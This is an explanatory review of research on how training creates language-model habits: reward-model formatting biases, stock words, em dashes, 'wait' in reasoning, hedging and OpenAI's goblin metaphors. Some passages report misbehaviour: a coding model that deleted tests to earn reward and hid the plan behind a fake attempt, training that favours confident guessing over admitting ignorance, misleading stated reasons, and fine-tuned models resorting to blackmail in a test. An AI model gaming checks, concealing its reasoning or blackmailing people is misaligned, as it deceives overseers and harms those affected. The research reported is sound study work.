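A reward model can learn a bias towards lists or bold type from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with either feature from a collection of preference judgments, leaving 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs in which the list version won, or 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

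The team then used the biased reward models to train language models. Some runs used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning step. The trained models used more bold type and lists, especially under PPO and a version of DPO that kept sampling new answers. Because the experimenters had added the bias themselves, this is strong evidence that unintended reward can produce heavy formatting.

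With the filtered data, the reward model was almost indifferent to lists, but training with it still made lists more common. Hitchhiking on well-organised answers could explain this, but 200 pairs are too few to rule out a small direct preference for lists.

### Whether readers want the formatting

Rewarding lists is a mistake only if readers don't find them helpful. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested readers' preferences by showing people the same rewritten pairs they had shown the graders. They used 100 questions for each of five features and took the majority view of three people on each pair.

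Graders chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred lists about as strongly as the reward models did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of pairs. Language models acting as judges chose flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

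Lists have therefore become more common mostly because readers choose them, at least when comparing two answers to a short question. By the definitions used so far, this falls between real usefulness and unintended reward, depending on whether the list makes the answer clearer or only makes it look organised. Comparisons of single answers also don't measure how irritating lists become with repetition, so people can prefer the list each time and still dislike a model that always writes them.

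Jargon may be an example of how a reward model comes to reward something readers do not want. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where it was the main difference. One explanation is that jargon had hitchhiked on better answers in the training data, and the reward model learned to score the jargon itself. The language model would then be rewarded unintentionally for using jargon. Another explanation, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that people notice a feature more when the rewriting isolates it.

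These biases persist. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) aims to correct five of them, including preferences for long answers and for many paragraphs.

### "Delve" and human feedback

Soon after chatbots came into wide use, "delve", "intricate" and "realm" suddenly became more common in scientific writing. A popular explanation was that the people who rate answers for AI companies like these words. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this in two steps in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

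They first compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B with Meta's finished version, which had been through preference training. Each model continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and produced more than two million words.

| Word | Uses per million words, base model | Uses per million words, finished model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
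| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |

Earlier studies had identified 32 words as typical of AI writing, and 28 of them were more common in the finished model. The size of each increase is uncertain, since a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. The finished model had also learned from example answers, so preference training is not the only possible cause, though Juzek and Ward consider it the most plausible.

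The second step tested whether raters like the words the model favoured. The researchers had the finished model write many versions of the same abstracts, then formed 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained far more of those words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 judgments after removing careless ones. The raters chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

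A preference that slight could still matter. Reward models usually convert a preference into a difference in score by assuming that

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A 52.4% preference then corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.524/0.476)\approx 0.096$. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities changes by a factor of $e^{0.096/\beta}$, which is about 2.6 when $\beta=0.1$ and about 11 when $\beta=0.04$. But the two versions differed in many words, so the effect of any single word should be smaller, and increases of 30- or 80-fold are hard to explain this way.

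The evidence for the preference is also weaker than it appears. Juzek and Ward report a significant result from a test that treats all judgments as independent, although each person rated many pairs and each pair had more than 100 ratings. Their second analysis accounts for this, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero instead of 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a result 2.4 points above 50% could easily be chance.

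The word with the largest increase was "nuanced", but when the version with more of the favoured words included it, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off. They did not test "delve", because they discarded every version with one of the 21 best-known AI words to avoid a backlash against those words.

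Unintended reward remains a reasonable explanation for stock words, but this experiment gives it only weak support. Hitchhiking would also explain them if they tend to appear in fluent, confident answers that raters prefer for other reasons. Replacing single words with synonyms in finished answers would help distinguish the two explanations, provided the experimenter scored the answers with the reward model used to train the language model.

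### Stock names, contrasts and dashes

Models also have stock phrases when they write fiction. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each of several models with human text. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do, a ratio that is so high partly because the name is rare in human writing. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do.

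Models from the same family overused similar phrases, and these phrases differed between families. Shared training data, a shared grader or a habit inherited from an earlier model could produce this pattern, but separate accidents in each model's training would not. The same three causes could also explain the creature metaphors in OpenAI's models.

Usefulness probably doesn't explain these phrases. Paech and colleagues built a program that goes back whenever a listed phrase appears in a model's output and makes the model generate that part again. It removed all the listed phrases from Gemma's stories, and the quality score from a GPT-5 judge rose slightly. Retraining the model to avoid the phrases removed 83% to 92% of them and changed the score by less than 1%.

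The em dash is the best-known punctuation habit of language models. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that em dashes have become more common in medRxiv preprints, medical papers posted before peer review. It suggests two possible causes of the models' habit, training on professionally edited prose and rewards for setting ideas off clearly, but does not test either.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured em dash use in twelve models in February and March 2026, using essays on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, DeepSeek V3 used 7.0 and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, but one reached 17, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range.

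Markdown, a set of plain-text symbols for headings, lists and bold type, is common in training data. Freeburg proposes that models learn from it to mark boundaries with dashes, and that raters then reward the result. When Freeburg told the models to write plain prose, headings and bullets almost vanished, but many dashes remained.

The comparison with a base model gives little support to the first half of this account. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, far fewer than the human average, and the finished version wrote none. The rate in other companies' models probably rose after pretraining. Rewards from raters could have raised it, but so could the example answers that companies use before reinforcement learning. Freeburg did not test whether raters prefer text with dashes.

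## "Wait", self-checking and hedging in reasoning

Before answering, reasoning models write out long working, known as a reasoning trace, which often includes words like "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 such words per response across 6,023 responses, and 37% of them were "wait". Unlike an em dash in an essay, "wait" might help a model reach the right answer, because its later tokens depend on what it has already written. Writing "wait" could therefore be a useful skill, a superstition or something in between.

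### Where "wait" comes from

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the model seemed to learn to reconsider what it had written. Such reconsideration often begins with "wait" or "alternatively". Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions and found that it wrote "aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning.

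Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through 120 models and training checkpoints. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt. A model can therefore learn a great deal from right-or-wrong rewards while rarely using the word.

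Models usually pick up "wait" from their training data. Of 14 models trained on reasoning traces from a base model that didn't use the word, 13 began using it. OLMo 3's developers released every stage of its training, which makes it possible to see when that model adopted the word.

| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| After general pretraining | 0.04 |
| After mid-training, which added reasoning traces | 4.0 |
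| Finished base model | 4.9 |
| Highest point during reinforcement learning | 17.0 |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12.4 |

Reinforcement learning also made "wait" more common in Xiaomi's MiMo, from 4.95 to 6.62 uses. But when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 base model with their own version of GRPO, its use of "wait" fell slightly over 400 steps, whereas in the official run it had risen by 58% at the same point. Growth is therefore not inevitable, even from the same starting model. The two recipes differed in several ways and each was run only once, so the cause of the growth can't be determined from this comparison.

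In another experiment, they came close to planting a harmless trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", which made the model write the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6% and the model did not write "wait" once in three million tokens.

Answer length does not seem to fully explain this decline. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers hit the token limit and earned no reward, but "wait" also nearly disappeared from finished answers when the limit was much higher. A neutral opener, "Next,", fell to 12% of its starting rate when inserted in the same way. Training therefore seems to have reduced artificial openers in general, and "wait" most of all. Reinforcement learning evidently does not preserve every habit that accompanies correct solutions.

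### Evidence that checking helps

The habit of self-checking may matter more than the word "Wait". In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar, low level, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen2.5 solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 3.2 about 30%.

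Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. To test whether this mattered, the team fine-tuned Llama on solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed the same behaviour. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. It did equally well when the example solutions all reached wrong answers but still included checking and backtracking. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

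This is strong evidence that checking and backtracking were useful in this game, where trial and error is a natural strategy. In the same experiment, when the examples contained all four behaviours under study, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. But each of those two survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking. It may have been reinforced just because it appeared alongside backtracking, or it may have been useful when the model had fewer alternatives.

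In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the word more directly. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, without reinforcement learning. When the model tried to stop reasoning, a program could block the stop and add "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and the added word led it to recount and find three. Doing this repeatedly raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME exam from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems.

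They also compared different words, blocking the stop twice each time.

| What the program did | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked the stop, added nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Added "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Added "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

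"Wait" beat "Hmm" by one AIME problem, so the table gives little reason to think the word is special. But the model solved 14 more problems on MATH-500 and 9 more on GPQA Diamond with "Wait" than with nothing added. Adding a word that prompts reconsideration therefore seems to make better use of the extra length than just preventing the model from stopping. The gains over letting the model stop were small, though.

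Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, estimated how much information a model's internal activity at each token carried about the correct answer. The estimate jumped at no more than 5% of tokens, and the words associated with these peaks included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Banning such words significantly lowered accuracy on maths tests, while banning an equal number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. But "so" and "therefore" are common in mathematics. Unless the random tokens were about as common, banning them would be expected to matter less, even if the peaks meant nothing.

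Kou and colleagues tested whether OLMo 3 writes "wait" in response to mistakes. They gave the model the beginning of a correct solution, or a copy with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether the word appeared within the next two sentences.

| OLMo 3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 27.2 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 48.3 points |

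The difference is a contingency measure like $\Delta P$, with an error in place of a reward. A purely superstitious "wait" should have become more common whether or not there was an error, but it became more strongly associated with errors. The test does not show that the model then corrected the error, and it covers only arithmetic errors that the experimenters inserted.

### Evidence that much of it is unnecessary

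Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, took three already trained reasoning models and banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check", by making their probability almost zero. They tested the models on maths competitions.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
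| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Each AIME figure comes from five attempts at 30 problems, so a change of 2 points is only three attempts. Any trace that reached 32,768 tokens without finishing also counted as wrong, which slightly favours shorter traces. Even so, the models clearly did well without these words. A prompt meant to make the models skip their reasoning hurt accuracy far more. It lowered QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 to 46.7%, although the model still did some reasoning.

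The ban did more harm on questions about images. Kimi-VL, a smaller model, lost between 1.8 and 7.3 points on four tests while its answers shrank by 40% to 60%, so some of what the ban removed must have been useful.

*First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in a trace with the final one across eight models and found that later reflection mostly confirmed the first answer. It also found that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Counts by Kou and colleagues show a similar imbalance. During reinforcement learning, OLMo 3's use of "wait" rose from 4.6 to 17.1 per 1,000 tokens on grade-school problems, but only from 5.0 to 7.4 on AIME 2024.

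Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but that answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. This is weaker evidence than the other two results, because reflection is needed more often when an answer is going wrong, so it can accompany failure even if it improves the chance of success. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same problem with answer length. When they sampled answers until one fitted within a length limit, accuracy was higher under shorter limits. They suggest that short answers tend to be ones that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

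Adding "Wait" does not reliably help other models either. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same. Most answers barely changed, and on some problems the models switched back and forth between answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tried the method on a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had learned to reason within a fixed budget of about 4,000 tokens. The model used more tokens but did not recover the gains that longer reasoning normally gives.

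### How both sets of results can hold

The two sets of experiments partly measure different things, because banning a word does not ban the behaviour it usually introduces. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) examined two small models that had learned from DeepSeek's traces, and AI judges classified more than 90% of the steps that opened with "Wait" as reflection. But a model can also reflect without saying so. Wang and colleagues show an answer in which Qwen3-32B, unable to write the banned words, still identified a false solution to an equation and discarded it. Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar change in Qwen during training. At first it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without comment.

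A useful check can also confirm the answer nearly every time. Suppose a model's first answer is right 95% of the time, and a check corrects half of the wrong answers but spoils 1% of the right ones. The check changes fewer than 4 answers in 100, yet it raises accuracy from 95% to about 96.6%. In a large training run, that difference is more than enough to reinforce the habit of checking.

A second check is less useful because the remaining mistakes are ones the first check missed. If it corrects only a tenth of them and again makes 1% of the right answers wrong, accuracy falls to about 95.9%. So a second "wait" can lower accuracy even when the first raised it, which would explain why adding the word sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't.

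The same arithmetic applies to the error test. After reinforcement learning, OLMo 3 is nearly three times as likely to use "wait" after an error as after a correct step. If one step in ten contained a mistake, about three-quarters of its uses of the word would still follow correct steps, so most would look pointless to a reader.

Training does little to remove surplus checks, because updates for and against a check that neither helps nor harms cancel on average. Extra tokens don't reduce the reward unless the answer reaches the length limit or the developers penalise length. An established habit is also slow to change. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* reports that models gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88 where it occurred. At that level, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.11, compared with 0.25 at even odds, so a given difference in reward changes the habit less than half as fast.

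The useful core of self-checking is therefore a skill, and many of the extra checks apply it where it isn't needed. Neither is superstition in Skinner's sense. The case for superstition is stronger when we look at how OLMo 3 used "wait" late in training. The model increasingly dropped the comma after the word, and chains such as "Wait, wait" became almost twice as common among its uses of it. When Kou and colleagues sampled with less randomness, the rate of "wait" reached 76.5 per 1,000 tokens and 29% of the answers hit the length limit, which looks more like getting stuck than checking. These changes could be chance drift, but we can't tell from a single training run whether they would happen again.

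Counts of reflection are unreliable. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning. The experts' labels showed the share of sentences that revised earlier work rising from 1.3% to 15.9%, but one AI judge's labels showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9%. Gandhi and colleagues also used an AI judge to count behaviours, but their main result is based on puzzle scores, which this problem does not affect.

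### Hedging

In a reasoning trace, a hedge such as "perhaps" or "I'm not certain" may lead the model to try something else, much as "wait" does. In the final answer, a hedge shows the reader how far to trust the result. Training can affect these two uses very differently.

An automatic check of the final answer doesn't measure how confidently the model presents it, but it discourages admitting ignorance when a guess might succeed. Suppose that in a group of ten answers, five say "I don't know" and five guess, and one guess is right. Under GRPO, the right guess has an advantage of +3 and the other nine answers about −0.33 each. The average advantage is +0.33 for guessing and −0.33 for admitting ignorance, so training favours guessing. This reward is unintended if the developers wanted an honest model.

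The pressure disappears once the model can no longer be right, as in the experiments by Feng and colleagues, where the model admitted failure only after it had failed. Chance seems to have influenced those results more than any consistent pressure did.

A model may also hedge its answers less often because it has improved. Suppose it hedges 40% of its answers to a question, and that its hedged answers are right 30% of the time and its unhedged answers 60% of the time. Hedged answers then make up 25% of the right answers. If training makes right answers more common and changes nothing else, the rate of hedging falls from 40% towards 25%, even if no grader penalises it. A fall in hedging during training therefore does not by itself show that the reward penalises hedging.

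A reward model can penalise doubt directly, because its score depends on the wording. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that suggests this happens: reward models gave higher scores to otherwise identical answers that stated more confidence. As with stock words, even a slight difference in score could have a large effect. However, a grader could treat a confidence figure at the end of an answer differently from a "perhaps" in the middle. To measure the effect of each, an experimenter could write two versions of every answer, with and without it, and compare their scores. Right and wrong answers should be tested separately, since a good grader ought to reward confidence in right answers and doubt in wrong ones.

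Hedging words can also come from imitation. Of the 14 models that learned from reasoning traces, only Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B rarely wrote "wait", but it opened sentences with "perhaps" 28 times and with "but" 98 times per 1,000 tokens. A model that writes "perhaps" this often is not necessarily less sure than one that writes "wait". Kou and colleagues make a similar point about methods that estimate a model's uncertainty by counting such words. Because further training can make a model use the same word more or less readily, researchers have to measure the word's meaning again for each version of the model.

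### Reasoning left over from training

Some reasoning may persist after it has stopped being useful. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) compares such text to a vestigial organ, which remains after evolution has left it without its original function. The main example is an experiment in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve or reject loan applications and rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians.

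Biddulph's explanation has three stages:

1. Early in training, a trace that mentions the applicant's nationality makes the rewarded decision more likely, so training reinforces the mention.
2. The model gradually learns to apply the rule directly when it gives its decision, without writing anything about it first.
3. The mention no longer affects the reward, so training stops reinforcing it but has no reason to remove it either.

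If this is right, the finished model should do well without its trace. Arditi tested this by making the model give its recommendation immediately. With a trace, its decisions followed the rule 99.5% of the time. Without one, they followed it 73.6% of the time under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That reading is generous, because if guessing between two options is right half the time, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The unfamiliar format may explain the loss, but the reasoning may also have helped the model answer. A fairer test would replace the trace with irrelevant text of the same length, or briefly train the model to answer without a trace.

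The loan experiment also shows why training can make a model's stated reasons less accurate. In one version, the hidden rule was to approve applicants whose net income was negative. Discussing income would lead the model to favour people with a high income, which was the wrong decision, so training made such discussion rarer. When discussing the relevant fact tended to lead to the right decision, training made it more common. Neither result is superstition, even where the stated reasons became misleading, because the text affected the reward by influencing the decision.

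Biddulph applies the same idea to a programming model from OpenAI that could earn its reward by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the outcome, the model stated this plan briefly. When OpenAI also penalised any mention of the plan, the model wrote what looked like a long attempt at the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the long attempt was left over from a time when the model really tried to solve the problem.

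A commenter objected that a penalty on length would probably remove most vestigial text. Biddulph agreed, but warned that it could also encourage a model to shorten its reasoning until people can't follow it. So the argument applies mainly to training that doesn't penalize length.

### Repeated words and illegible passages

OpenAI's o3 sometimes repeated words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" many times in a row in its reasoning traces. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes. One is that such words are "spandrels", a term from biology for by-products that serve no function. If a model reasons well, then repeats a word needlessly, and still gets the answer right, training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

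This is superstition in Skinner's sense, but the argument is incomplete. Equally successful answers without the stumble are reinforced too, which cancels the stumble's gains on average. The habit can still grow by chance. In a Meta report quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's post, gibberish usually lowered the reward and faded early in training, but it could increase later when some successful answers containing it were reinforced. This is consistent with growth by chance, but the quoted remark does not show whether the gibberish contributed to those successes.

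1a3orn also suggests that the strange text might help the model get unstuck by pushing earlier reasoning further back in the trace, as a walk can help a person. Jozdien, who has studied illegible traces, takes a middle position in a comment on the post. The words may not be part of the reasoning, but each extra token gives the model another round of internal computation, so removing them might slightly worsen its performance. If the text is a pure spandrel, removing it should cause little or no loss. These two predictions are so close that an experiment would need many answers to tell them apart.

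Part of the evidence for illegible reasoning has turned out to be faulty. Jozdien reported that DeepSeek's R1 often wrote gibberish on hard science questions. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but used a different company to run the model. On a scale where higher scores mean less legible text, the average fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish.

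Most of R1's gibberish therefore seems to have come from a badly configured copy of the model, not from its training. Jozdien found the result convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims, but pointed out that illegible text could still be better than no text, even if legible reasoning would be better than both. The rerun did not test this possibility. The criticism does not apply to o3, whose odd vocabulary nostalgebraist regards as a different phenomenon from R1's random jumble.

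o3 is hard to study from outside because OpenAI does not release the model or its training checkpoints. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes difficulties in reproducing its behaviour in open models and in using AI judges to detect it. With an open model that did show the behaviour, an experimenter could resample from just before the repetition begins, which would avoid the unfamiliar format that weakened the loan test.

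## How a reinforced habit spreads, persists and is removed

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare published account of a company tracing an odd habit through its own training runs. Its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers on unrelated subjects. The habit was strongest in one optional personality, but it also appeared in ordinary answers and in a later model that never offered that personality.

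### The goblins in OpenAI's models

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and included creature words in the check because a safety researcher had seen a few. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

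GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger increase, and many of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This setting told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". According to Charter97's *OpenAI объяснила, откуда в ChatGPT взялись «гоблины»* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the findings, creature metaphors under Nerdy rose by 3,881.4%, or about 40-fold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere.

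*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a site where people compare models, confirmed the pattern in its own traffic, but the post's own tests did not reproduce it. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it did not mention goblins in any of ten replies about fantasy and adventure. These prompts asked about creatures or fantasy directly, whereas the habit was to use creatures as metaphors. The samples were also very small. If a word appears in one answer in 100, a sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time.

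### What the grader rewarded

The Nerdy instructions ask for playfulness, so they could have produced some mentions of goblins on their own. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the rollouts with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would happen in about half of them.

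Comparing answers to the same task is the right approach, but it measures contingency, not causation. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout and scored higher for that reason. OpenAI's account is ambiguous. In one place OpenAI says it unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors, which would be unintended reward. In another it says it rewarded a playful style and that some of the rewarded answers contained creature words, which could equally describe hitchhiking.

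Unintended reward is the better explanation. Creature metaphors are playful, so a grader looking for playfulness would probably score an answer lower without one. The size of the increase also supports this explanation. If training had only made high-scoring answers more common, a 40-fold rise would mean that those answers had mentioned goblins at least 40 times as often as the average answer from the start. But the comparison spans more than one model release, so other changes may have contributed. OpenAI could test whether the grader rewarded the metaphor by replacing "goblin" with "bug" or "problem" in finished answers and scoring both versions with the original grader.

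It is harder to say why the habit involved goblins in particular. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* pointed out that creatures have long been part of programmers' humour, and quoted an old Unix manual in which a gnome collects what the user types. The model could have learned such imagery in pretraining. A grader that rewards whimsical creatures would reward goblins and gnomes alike, and the more common of two equally rewarded habits grows faster, so a chance lead for goblins may have widened during training. This is speculation, and testing it would require repeating the training several times.

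### Spread to ordinary answers

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

Shared parameters would produce this pattern. Suppose training under the Nerdy prompt raises the logit for a creature metaphor by $c$, and the same change carries over to ordinary prompts. In both settings the odds of the metaphor are then multiplied by the same factor:

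$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{c}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a rare word, the odds are almost equal to the probability. If the rate under the Nerdy prompt rises from 0.5% to 5%, a rate of 0.01% elsewhere rises to about 0.1%. The ratio between the two rates hardly changes, which also explains how the habit could spread everywhere and still look like a quirk of one personality.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The Nerdy reward did not apply to ordinary answers, so the spread of creatures to those answers is closer to superstition than their original growth. But the cause was still a real reward in another setting rather than a coincidence. Some other reward that applied to ordinary answers might also have favoured creatures. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would show how much of the increase depended on it.

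Habits do not always spread like this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gave a personality test to a model whose unsafe behaviour depended on an invented word. The model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy without the word, and near the top of the scale on all three when the word was in its system prompt. Feng and colleagues also confined a thank-you phrase to prompts with a particular marker, using training examples that showed the model when to leave the phrase out as well as when to use it. A reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt gives the model no such information about ordinary answers.

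### From one model to the next

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word, and the word becomes more common in rollouts. Developers then reuse rollouts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, so the model becomes more likely to produce the word again.

Training on a model's answers does not by itself amplify a habit. If a word appears in a fraction $q$ of the examples and a fraction $p$ of the model's own answers, imitation shifts the word's logit by an amount proportional to $q-p$. In a random sample of the model's own answers, $q=p$ on average, so the average shift is zero. The habit grows only if the examples mention goblins more often than the model ordinarily would, which could happen if developers chose high-scoring rollouts or mixed in some from the Nerdy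 personality.

A small share of Nerdy answers in the training examples would be enough to spread the habit. If the examples had the same mix as ChatGPT's traffic, with 2.5% from Nerdy, but left out the personality prompts, goblins would be almost three times as common in them as in ordinary answers. The model would then learn to mention goblins without being asked for a nerdy style.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuned behaviour carries over between contexts, deliberately built a dataset of this kind. A small Qwen model answered 10,000 ordinary user prompts under instructions that began like the Nerdy prompt and required it to mention a goblin. The dataset includes only the answers that did. When a user asked for the time in Perth, for example, the answer appealed to "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

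OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* shows that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the drawing looked more like a goblin.

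The reused data probably contributed to this increase, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the model directly.

Experiments on Google's models give better evidence that imitation can pass on habits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, reports fine-tuning the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The researchers changed only which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, but both habits largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers.

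The model that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date less often than its teacher did but blackmailed more often, so a habit can become more frequent as it passes from one model to another. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of the safety-related traits it examined in Gemini to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Other companies' models may differ.

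### Why a habit need not fade

Skinner's pigeon nearly stopped hopping after the food stopped. Ordinary use does not change a released model's parameters, so a model with a habit of mentioning goblins does not become less likely to mention them when the habit goes unrewarded.

Further reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove the habit either. Under GRPO, equal rewards neither strengthen nor weaken it, and rewards that differ for an unrelated reason, such as whether the code in the answer works, have no effect on average on how often goblins appear. Removing a faulty reward therefore stops it from strengthening the habit but does not reverse its earlier growth.

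A constant baseline has no effect on the average update, whether it is too high or too low. A baseline left over from higher rewards would therefore not produce something like extinction, even though every answer would score below it.

A KL penalty is the closest thing to extinction in this kind of training. If the reward ignores the habit, the penalty moves the habit's logit $z$ on average by an amount proportional to

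$$-\beta\,p(1-p)\,(z-z_{\text{ref}})$$

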